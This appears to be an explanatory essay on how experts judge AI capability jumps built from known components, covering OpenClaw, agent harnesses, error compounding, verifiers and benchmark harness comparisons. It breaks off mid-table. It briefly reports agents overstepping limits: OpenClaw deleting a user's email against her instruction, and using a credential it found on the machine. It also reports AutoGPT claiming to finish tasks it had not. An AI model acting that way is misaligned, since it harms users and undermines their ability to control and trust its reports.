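# How experts judge AI capability jumps built from known components

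## What is a capability jump from known components?

A capability jump from known components is a large rise, over a short time, in the tasks an AI system can complete, brought about by integration. In integration, engineers take components that someone has already published or put to use, such as a language model, a web browser and a program that runs commands, and join them into one working system. AI systems also gain abilities when researchers discover a new method or a company trains a much larger model.

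Such jumps create a difficulty for anyone who relies on experts to judge what AI can do. Someone who builds AI systems may recognise every part of a new system and correctly say that none of the parts is new. One hypothesis is that this person will therefore underrate the whole system, but that could easily be wrong, because many combinations of familiar parts have been rightly dismissed as unimportant.

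### OpenClaw and its parts

OpenClaw, a personal assistant program that spread very quickly in January 2026, is a recent example. It is free, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. People use it to send email, manage calendars and check in to flights. The program uses an existing AI model, which the user chooses. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* stresses that it is not a new model itself.

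Its creator, the developer Peter Steinberger, said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw* that he had wanted such an assistant since April 2025 but moved on to other things because he assumed the big AI laboratories would all be working on one. When it still did not exist in November, he built a prototype in an hour. It passed incoming WhatsApp messages to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and sent the replies back to WhatsApp. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the project's names through its version history, from "Warelay" on 24 November to "OpenClaw" on 30 January. By mid-February some 600 people had contributed code, and the project had 196,000 stars, the bookmarks that users leave on the code-sharing site GitHub.

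OpenClaw is built from ordinary parts. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a central gateway program, connections to chat services and browsers, and a memory made of plain text files. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a developer's post, describes the rest. OpenClaw can act without a fresh request because a cron job (the standard Unix way to run something on a schedule, in use since the 1970s) wakes the program every 30 minutes by default. Its "skills" are short scripts with instructions attached.

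The combination of these parts surprised even Steinberger. He had built support only for text and images, but when he absent-mindedly sent a voice message, OpenClaw replied. It had received a file with no extension, read the file's header to identify the audio format, converted the file with a common media tool, found a password for OpenAI's services on the machine, and sent the audio to OpenAI for transcription. Nobody had programmed that sequence. This is a single anecdote, and Steinberger has more reason than anyone to tell it, but the Scientific American reporter saw something similar when the assistant was given voice memos to transcribe and found and installed transcription software by itself.

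On the morning of the interview, Steinberger had read a post dismissing OpenClaw because there was "no magic in it", just a list of things it does. He answered that magic often comes from bringing together things that already exist. He and the critic agreed about OpenClaw's parts and may have disagreed only about how impressed to be.

### From a model to an agent

A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Training sets its internal numbers, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that models are also stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one call to the next. Software that seems to remember a conversation sends the whole conversation again with each call.

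Suppose a shop's program should take 10% off any order of £100 or more. A test checks that an order of exactly £100 costs £90, and the test fails. In a plain chat window, the model can offer advice, but the programmer has to paste in the code, try the suggestion, and paste back any error.

A harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that does this carrying automatically. When the programmer types "one test fails, fix it", the harness first assembles a prompt, the text that goes into the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) lists what the prompt contains in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the permissions in force, the current folder and finally the user's message. One of the tools runs shell commands, which programmers type to operate a computer.

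The model continues this prompt with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the shell tool and gives the command for running the tests. Nothing has run yet. The harness recognises the format, checks the permissions, runs the command and captures the output, which shows that a test expected 90 and got 100. It appends the tool call and the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then outputs a tool call to print the file with the discount rule, and the harness prints the file and appends its contents to the prompt. The next tool call edits the rule, changing "more than 100" to "100 or more", and the one after that reruns the tests, which pass. The model's last output contains no tool call, only a sentence telling the programmer about the fix, so the harness stops.

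An agent is a model in a harness that takes actions, receives the results and continues until it stops or finishes. The model in this example has the same weights as it did in the chat window, but when it guesses wrong, it now receives an error message within seconds, without a person having to relay it.

Willison says a simple loop takes a few dozen lines of code, but a good one takes much more work. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses, including OpenClaw, for *Harness Engineering* and found that they ranged from about 100 lines to around a million. All eleven, even the largest, navigate a codebase with conventional methods such as text search. None uses vector embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), which one might have expected in an AI product.

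Sanderson de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, gives a stricter definition with four conditions: a loop, tools, management of what enters and leaves the model's prompt, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. Managing the prompt can matter a lot. A model can take in only so much text at once, so harnesses "compact" long histories into summaries. In February 2026, a user named Summer Yue told OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until told to. According to her post, which Willison reproduced, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting her mail while she ran to the computer to stop it.

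### Integration and the other sources of progress

Integration leaves the model's weights fixed, as the harness did in the shop example. De Macedo describes it as engineering around the model rather than modifying it. Three other sources of progress do change the model. A new algorithm is a method nobody had before, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when Google researchers published it in 2017. More training compute means running a known training method with more arithmetic, usually on a larger model and more data. Further training takes an existing model and adjusts its weights with new examples or with rewards for success.

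In principle, one can measure how much of a jump comes from integration and how much from a better model. Let S(m, h) be the fraction of a fixed set of tasks that model m completes in harness h. The contribution of integration is S(old model, new harness) − S(old model, old harness), and the contribution of the better model is S(new model, old harness) − S(old model, old harness). The two need not add up to the total change. Any remainder comes from combining the new model with the new harness, because the new model can use something in the new harness that the old model could not.

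The borders are unclear in that remainder. Barbaste and colleagues mention Lingma SWE-GPT, a model whose developers trained it jointly with the software-engineering process in which it would later work. This is further training, since the model's weights changed, but the model learned to work inside a loop made of existing parts. Much of the gain may vanish outside that loop, and a model without this training may handle the loop's steps badly. The improvement therefore can't be cleanly divided between training and integration, and such cases are common now that developers often train models to use tools. Functions also move across the border. Bolin recounts that compaction in Codex began as a command the user typed to ask the model for a summary. It later became a service on OpenAI's servers that returns an encrypted item, so outsiders can no longer see what it contains.

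OpenClaw is a mixed case. In spring 2023 a program called AutoGPT had put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a loop with internet access, and it was briefly very popular. It got stuck in loops, made things up and ran up bills, and by the end of the year most people had forgotten it. If a similar arrangement worked much better in 2026, better models must be a large part of the reason. Steinberger's experience supports this. His automated attempts to convert part of an earlier project to another programming language "failed miserably", but four or five months later Codex got the conversion basically right overnight from a single prompt, though with a different target language. To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, someone would have to test AutoGPT's harness with a 2026 model and OpenClaw with a 2023 one.

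OpenClaw may not have been a capability jump at all. Krebs on Security (2026) noted that established assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot could also do these things, and said the difference was that OpenClaw acted without waiting for a command. UNU's *The lobster in the machine* attributes the change to access, since earlier agent frameworks required users to write code and OpenClaw required them to send a WhatsApp message. Making a system easier to use doesn't mean it can do more, and GitHub stars don't measure how many people can use it or what it can do. OpenClaw is therefore better evidence of how experts react to known components than of the size of any jump.

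### Three claims in one hypothesis

The idea that experts underrate integration bundles together claims that need different evidence.

The mildest judgement experts make is that a system's techniques are not new. This is a novelty judgement, and publication dates can settle it. In OpenClaw's case it is broadly true, and OpenClaw's creator accepts most of it. It can also be harmless, because conference reviewers are supposed to ask what is new in a paper, and they can answer "nothing" without taking a view on what the system can do.

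A stronger claim is that experts see that the parts are old and conclude that little has changed or will change. That conclusion is a capability judgement, a claim about what a system can do or will soon do. Evidence for the stronger claim has to show people who believed little had changed or would change because the parts were old, and who turned out to be wrong. There are fewer such people in the OpenClaw case than one might expect.

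The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, comes closest. He found OpenClaw "eerily similar" to AutoGPT and expected it to last only slightly longer. That now looks like an underestimate. OpenClaw was still putting out major releases in September 2026 (InfoQ, *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents*, 2026), and that month OpenAI launched its own always-on personal agents, called Dots. Hillary Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a Dot as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model with a cloud computer, a browser and connections to more than 4,000 apps, all familiar kinds of components. But Marcus argued from reliability, not from the age of the parts. He said that language models make errors that are hard to predict, and that AutoGPT used to report finishing tasks it had not finished.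 These reasons would apply just as well to a system full of new techniques. His main worry was security, and that worry has held up well. *Agents Unleashed* reported exposed passwords and malicious skills within weeks.

Other experts also judged that the parts were not new, but did not infer that the whole was unimportant. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel, whom Marcus quotes, called the system "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences", meaning he thought the parts were old but the effects were larger. The academic Daniel Binns (2026) argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that the excitement over novelty was misplaced, but that planning, tool use and execution had come under one system of control. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, described programs of this type as a new layer on top of existing agents and found them "awesome". The developer Josip Antolis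 looked into how the system works and concluded in *I Tried Recreating OpenClaw* that the hype was real.

The strongest claim is that experts underrate integration more often than they underrate other advances. If they underrate new algorithms and larger training runs just as often, the cause is general caution about AI progress rather than familiarity with the parts. Testing the claim requires expert judgements about several kinds of advance with known outcomes, including cases where experts expected too much. More stories like OpenClaw, even famous ones about ChatGPT or AlphaGo, are not enough because people remember and retell the cases that experts underrated.

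### Whose judgement counts

The hypothesis concerns practitioners, people who build, study or test AI systems for a living. Steinberger and Karpathy clearly qualify, as does Hamiel, who has studied how attackers can exploit AI coding agents. A journalist who tries the program for a week does not qualify, even if the resulting review is good. Practitioners can also have a commercial interest in what they judge. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI models run on, called OpenClaw "definitely the next ChatGPT", according to *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026).

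Two other groups often appear as "experts" in the same surveys, and combining them with practitioners would confound the test. Specialists in another field, such as virologists, know how hard a laboratory procedure is but may never have seen a harness. If they underrate what an agent could do in their field, the likely cause is that they know too little about the components, which is the opposite of the mechanism the hypothesis proposes. Generalist forecasters, who estimate probabilities for many kinds of questions, may know little about either subject and rely mostly on past rates of change. If familiarity with the components causes people to underrate integration, practitioners should underrate it more than both of these groups do, and the gap should shrink or disappear for advances that rest on a new method.

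## Why can familiar parts produce a sudden jump?

Most useful work takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the rest. In a system that works this way, the qualities of the parts multiply, so a modest change in one part, new or decades old, can greatly change the whole. Real AI systems only partly meet the assumptions behind this multiplication.

### Small gains at every step

Suppose an agent gets each step of a 50-step task right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task. The agent's chance of success is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% per step, the chance rises to about 61%.

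Now the agent stays at 95% but gains a familiar part, a checker such as an automated test, which catches 90% of errors and allows one retry. The agent either gets the step right at once (0.95) or makes an error that the checker catches and then succeeds on the retry (0.05 × 0.90 × 0.95, about 0.043). Success per step rises to about 99.3%, and success on the whole task rises from 8% to about 70%, even though the agent itself is no better than before.

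How much of this anyone notices depends on the length of the tasks they try:

| Success per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 95% with the checker | 96% | 70% | 3% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

On short tasks the checker looks like a convenience, and on very long ones it hardly helps.

The 70% also depends on how accurate the checker is and how often retries succeed. If the checker also wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, and the system accepts whatever the retry produces, task success falls to about 55%. If instead an agent that has just made an error gets the retry right only half the time, task success falls from 70% to about 25%.

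*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a task can have before the chance of completing it falls below a chosen level s. If accuracy per step is a constant p and errors are never corrected, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Progress can therefore appear to be slowing on single-step tests while the feasible length of a task is still growing quickly.

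In another test, models added up long series of numbers from a list in the prompt. The test measured the longest series each model could handle in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If each model's accuracy were the same at every step, this fivefold gap would correspond to accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95% per step.

### Evidence from long tasks

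If every step carries the same independent risk of failure, doubling the length of a task should square its success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared this idea with data from METR, a research organisation. METR had run AI agents on 170 mostly technical tasks and estimated how long people need for each. A model with a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted the agents' results about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Under this model, each agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

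Under the constant-risk model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, they were about a quarter as long (15 minutes against 59). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) puts the 80% lengths at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths. So the constant-risk model was roughly right but too optimistic about short tasks.

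In February 2026, Ord withdrew the claim of a constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted curves that let the risk of failure change during a task, and for every model the risk seemed to fall. In these curves, the success rate at task length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)ᵏ, where T is the length with 50% success and k = 1 means constant risk. The agents' k was about 0.6. This gives a success rate of about 35% at twice the length T, compared with 25% under constant risk, and 84% at a tenth of T, compared with 93%.

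But such curves can't show that the risk really falls during a task, as Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 90%. Average success is about 31% at 50 steps and 18% at 100 steps, twice the 9% that squaring would give. The risk appears to fall although it is constant within every task, because the longer the tasks are, the more completely the easy kind accounts for the successes. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

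Zhao also tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chains of simple arithmetic in which a 24-step task was exactly the first half of a 48-step task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 when 24 more steps followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens, the word fragments that models read. When the task for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, grew from 48 steps to 96, its accuracy on the first 48 fell by more than 30 percentage points.

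*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) describes a related loss. When a prompt combines several problems, models cut their reasoning on each by roughly the same proportion, and performance drops most on the problems that need long reasoning. Joining parts can therefore lower a part's success rate, so engineers can't assume that a rate measured in one system will hold in another.

One error also makes further errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in models' records of their own earlier turns. The more errors a record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, and larger models were no more resistant. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect. Removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it in the other models.

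*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more realistic work. In software engineering, the agents' next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of that gap may come from hard tasks, on which agents make many errors anyway. Even so, these rates suggest that a retry right after an error could work about half the time, which is the assumption that cut the checker's 70% to 25%.

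For the same average error rate, clustering also makes error-free runs more common, though it makes runs that go wrong harder to rescue. With the software-engineering rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, 9% of 50-step runs would have no errors, but because they cluster, 22% have none.

Direct tests of compounding have given mixed results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 runs, reports that success falls faster than independent steps would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but it achieved only 22.2%. Yet average success across the models fell less than predicted, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. The same calculation gives about 34%, or a little more because the models differ. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent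 compounding as a useful baseline, not an established law, which seems right.

### A million steps from old methods

Engineers can also design a system so that its errors are closer to independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with three familiar methods: splitting a task into small pieces, voting, and discarding suspicious answers. They used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, language models working alone went wrong within a few hundred moves.

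On each call, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system kept sampling answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw out any answer that was too long or badly formatted, because those were often signs of confusion. It finished the puzzle without an error.

If each vote is right with probability p, and one wrong answer competes with the right one, voting until one answer leads by k votes selects the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). When p is 99.9%, a system that takes one vote per move has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error, while a system that waits for a three-vote lead on each move has about a 99.9% chance.

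The formula needs p above 0.5 and independent errors. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong both times, so the errors were close to independent, although one move in the full run needed 18 rounds. The researchers also supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps in advance, which is rarely possible in ordinary work. (A short conventional program can solve the puzzle too, but they chose it as a test of endurance.)

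Sinha and colleagues had found that majority voting over complete replies only slightly lengthened the tasks their models could do. Long replies can go wrong in so many places that few of them agree. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of steps it covers. The same technique can therefore be almost worthless or essential, depending on where engineers use it, and someone who reads only the list of components can't tell which.

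### The last weak part

The parts of a real system differ in quality. Suppose a system has five parts that must all work, four with a success rate of 0.9 and one with 0.1. If they fail independently, the system succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. Raising the fifth part's success rate to 0.9 raises the system's to about 0.59. The average success rate of the parts has risen only from 0.74 to 0.90, but the system works nine times as often.

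*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies this arithmetic to economics. The theory is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, production consists of several tasks, each worker has some probability of doing a task without mistakes, and expected output is proportional to the product of those probabilities. Output therefore rises steeply with skill, and firms put their most careful workers together.

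In a model like this, the value of improving one part depends on all the others. Raising the fifth part from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.52 when the other four are at 0.9, but only 0.05 when they are at 0.5. An idea can therefore fail when someone first tries it and succeed unchanged years later. This may be part of what happened between AutoGPT and the agents of 2026.

Multiplication also makes it hard to say which part caused a jump. Suppose a system's success is the product of its model's quality and its harness's quality, and both rise from 0.3 to 0.9. Success rises from 0.09 to 0.81, a gain of 0.72. Improving either part alone would have added only 0.18. Those two gains add up to 0.36, so the other half of the total comes only from improving both. When researchers test a system by removing one part at a time, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo, the measured effect of each part therefore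 depends on which other parts are present.

Multiplying the parts' success rates doesn't always work for real systems, because one part can sometimes make up for another. OpenClaw had no support for voice messages, but when it received one, it found a transcription service by itself. Multiplying success rates would have given a zero chance of handling the message.

### Many attempts and a way to choose

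Kremer's model also assumes that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several unskilled ones, as the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains. AI developers can often make a similar substitution. A program can run a weak model 20 times and keep a good answer if it has a verifier, which accepts or rejects answers.

If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This assumes that attempts are independent, that every task has the same 10% chance, and that the verifier is perfect. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every right answer but also some wrong ones, and that the system stops at the first answer it accepts:

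| Wrong answers the verifier accepts | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer after 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| 1% | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| 10% | 52% | 47% | 1% |
| 30% | 27% | 73% | almost 0% |

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, the share of right answers never exceeds 53%, however many attempts the system makes.

On harder tasks, a larger share of the answers a verifier accepts are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives this share as (1 − α)ε/ρ, where α is the chance that an attempt is right, ε the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers, and ρ the share of all answers it accepts. If ε is 10%, about 9% of accepted answers are wrong on a task that the model gets right half the time, compared with 91% on a task that it gets right once in a hundred attempts. Human experts who rechecked accepted answers for the paper found more errors on problems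 that had needed more attempts, and language models acting as judges missed some of those errors.

Software tests are imperfect verifiers of this kind. They can pass wrong programs and reject right ones, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warned. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) penalized wrong programs that passed the tests, and found that further attempts soon stopped helping and then made results worse. This happened because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard ones for later attempts. Weaker models also produced more of these false successes, a link that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems. A weak model therefore can't always match a strong one by trying more often.

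The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful too. An average of 10% could mean that an agent always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, in which case 20 attempts still give 10%. Actual results fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in METR's data, 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

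Rahman and colleagues measured how much a real verifier can raise success rates. They trained a small model, Scout, on runs in which people had labeled the incorrect steps, then used it to choose among an agent's finished runs. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software repairs of SWE-bench, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, which tests biological data analysis. Using Scout eliminated nearly half of the failures on Terminal-Bench, but the gains on the other two benchmarks were small.

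The best of six general-purpose models identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs, though naming the exact step is harder than noticing that something went wrong. Assuming that a checker catches 90% of errors is therefore optimistic if the checker is another language model, but more reasonable if the environment does the checking. In the same study, software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their errors but still solved 72% of tasks, which the researchers attribute to failing tests and error messages. Computer-use agents usually noticed their errors but got less useful feedback, and solved 19%. The two kinds of task also differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. The results still fit the conclusion of *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the evidence, that a verifier helps when it brings independent evidence or makes different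 errors.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

A system can also seem to jump because of how people score it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the suddenness comes from the researcher's choice of measure.

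Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives credit only for an exact answer. If a model's accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its score goes from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. A count of correct digits would rise steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a pass mark on any continuous score can make a smooth rise look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that bigger models do perform better but that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

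The exact-answer score follows the same compounding formula, with digits in place of steps. Whether the jump matters depends on what the user needs. A teacher can give partial credit for nine correct digits out of ten, but a bank can't send money to the right account if one digit of the account number is wrong. For the bank, the jump in exact answers is a jump in usefulness, even though the underlying skill improved steadily. The same is true of most work people give agents. For example, a half-finished software repair may leave the program broken.

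Later studies found that changing the measure removes some jumps but not others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to one of the smooth replacement measures, which tracks only the probability a model gives to the right option in a multiple-choice question, because a model can improve on it without getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists several tasks on which sharp changes remained, including modular arithmetic and translation from French. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all.

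In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced some of the remaining jumps to a cause inside the model. They followed small language models through training, with ten runs at each of five sizes. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, the probability the model gave to the right continuation, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply. At the same moment, the model learned certain attention patterns, which determine which earlier pieces of text it uses.

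When the researchers copied those patterns into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared. The sequence task needed two kinds of pattern together, one that looks back to the previous item and one that copies. The ability again depended on the last weak part, this time inside a single model. The models were tiny and learned the patterns in training, so the experiment supports the general mechanism but isn't direct evidence of how much integration adds.

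### Predicting the whole from its parts

Someone who predicts a system's performance by adding up improvements will sometimes predict too much and sometimes too little. Near a threshold, the prediction will be far too low. Suppose reliability per step rises from 94% to 95%, which raises success on a 50-step task from 4.5% to 7.7%. If four more one-point gains in reliability, to 99%, each added as much, success would reach about 20%, but it actually reaches 61%.

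Now suppose engineers raise the success rates of the four good parts in the five-part system from 0.9 to 0.99, while the fifth stays at 0.1. Each of the four fails a tenth as often, but the system's success rate rises only from 7% to 10%. A forecaster who added up the four improvements would expect much more. The excitement about AutoGPT in 2023 fits this pattern, with the model as the weak part.

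This arithmetic doesn't depend on how old the parts are. A new training method and a better checker cause the same jump if each raises reliability per step from 95% to 99%. Multiplication can therefore explain why people misjudge capability jumps, but it is no reason to expect practitioners to underrate integration more than other advances. Practitioners may even have an advantage. One who has measured the parts and knows that a colleague is about to fix the weakest can predict the jump better than an outsider who sees only that the system fails.

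## How much do tools and harnesses add when measured?

Multiplying success rates shows only that a better harness could add a great deal or almost nothing. Researchers who kept the model fixed and changed the harness have found both, with scores changing by under 1 percentage point in some cases and more than 80 in others. Differences in the harnesses they compared and in the difficulty of the tasks explain most of this variation.

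### Gains converted into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early estimate that covers much more than harnesses. It reviews techniques that improve a language model after its main training and sorts them into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use tools such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the model's input text, for instance by adding solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements are programs, including agents, that organise the model's reasoning. Solution-choice enhancements generate several answers and pick one, and data enhancements produce better examples for further training.

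Papers on these techniques report gains on different tests, and ten points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each gain into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C and using the technique scores as well as a model trained with compute C′ without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

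One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers trained further to use five tools, including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. On tests of mathematics, factual knowledge and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train. A model without tools would need even more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer on these tests, so the gain is more than 20-fold. On question answering, Toolformer was compared with a model smaller than GPT-3 that took about 7 times Toolformer's compute to train, so the gain there is only known to be more than 7-fold. The further training took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

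Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and several had a gain above 20. The largest, more than 3,900, was for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. That was on tests of instruction following, and InstructGPT showed no gain on many other language tests. An enhancement may help with only one kind of task, whereas more training compute tends to help with all of them.

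These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, and the models compared in those papers often differ in more than the enhancement. The method also assumes that developers used the larger model's compute efficiently. By the standards researchers worked out two years later, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on too little text for its size. A better-trained model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute, so Toolformer's true gain may be below 20. People who introduce a technique also tend to test it where they expect it to help. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates together gave a fair idea of the typical gain. They also left open how gains combine, so one can't multiply a gain of 9 from step-by-step reasoning by a gain of 20 from tools and expect 180.

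Much of what Davidson and colleagues reviewed is further training rather than integration, since the developers of Toolformer and InstructGPT changed the weights. Of the three scaffolding entries in their summary, two had too little data for an estimate. The third, for agents, was a gain of more than 10 on short programming problems, at about 80 times the usual running cost. The well-known figures of 5 and 20, which they used to argue for a safety margin in tests of dangerous capabilities, therefore provide little evidence about harnesses.

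### From 34 points to less than 1

Later studies varied the harness directly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 software repairs drawn at random from SWE-bench, using a generalist harness and SWE-Agent, which was built for such repairs. GPT-5 solved 46% of the tasks with SWE-Agent and 12% with the generalist harness, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% and 34% (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, 2026).

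With only 50 tasks, a gap of 34 points is 17 tasks. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce it, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 18 to 50 points. The gap may also reflect a bad harness more than a good one. In the generalist harness, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 42% of the tasks while OpenAI's o3 solved none, at a cost of $586. Since o3 is a strong model, it probably failed because of some incompatibility with the harness.

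Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected nine entries from Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard that all used Claude Opus 4.6 but ran it in different harnesses. The scores ranged from 58.0% in Claude Code, the model developer's own harness, to 79.8% in ForgeCode. The margins of error are under 3 points, so most of this 22-point spread is real. But it compares the best and worst of nine entries, and teams can tune their harnesses to the leaderboard's tasks, so it may exaggerate how much the best harness would add elsewhere.

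In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found far smaller effects. They ran each of three open-weight models (which anyone can download) in three harnesses on 642 software tasks. One harness, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% to 96.6% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 96.0% to 97.7%. Only the weakest model, Inkling, varied much, from 84.1% to 91.6%. The harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Nearly all the rest was variation from run to run.

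Shares of variance make the effects of both harness and model look smaller than they are, because the outcome of a single run depends mostly on the task and on luck. They also exaggerate the ratio between the two effects, because variance is a squared quantity. The published scores imply a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the mean) of about 1.3 points among the harnesses' averages and about 3.8 among the models' averages. The choice of model therefore mattered about three times as much as the choice of harness, although its share of variance was about nine times as large.

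### Why the results disagree

Zhang, Xu and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their own experiment, with three models, three harnesses and 100 software repairs, harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. But they had chosen models that were nearly tied on a leaderboard and harnesses that were deliberately different. The full harness had retries, checks and a way to shorten a long history, and the minimal one had none of these. Moving from minimal to full raised the average score from 53% to 63%.

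In this experiment, the standard deviation of the harness averages is about 4 points, while that of the model averages is less than 1. Under Dan and colleagues' method, even these harnesses would explain only about 0.7% of the variance in single runs. Most of the contrast between the two papers therefore comes from the choice of models, because the harness seems to dominate more when the models are more alike. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability and to long tasks. They also report that two models swapped ranks between harnesses in six of nine comparisons, but if the three models were equally good, about half of the comparisons would show a swap by chance.

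The difficulty of the tasks matters at least as much. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which are much harder than those in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Depending on the harness, GLM-5.3 scored from 32% to 43% and Kimi K3 from 11% to 29%. The same models' scores hardly varied on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where both were already above 95% and a better harness could add less than 5 points.

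The full results on those 63 tasks show a further pattern:

| Tasks solved | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
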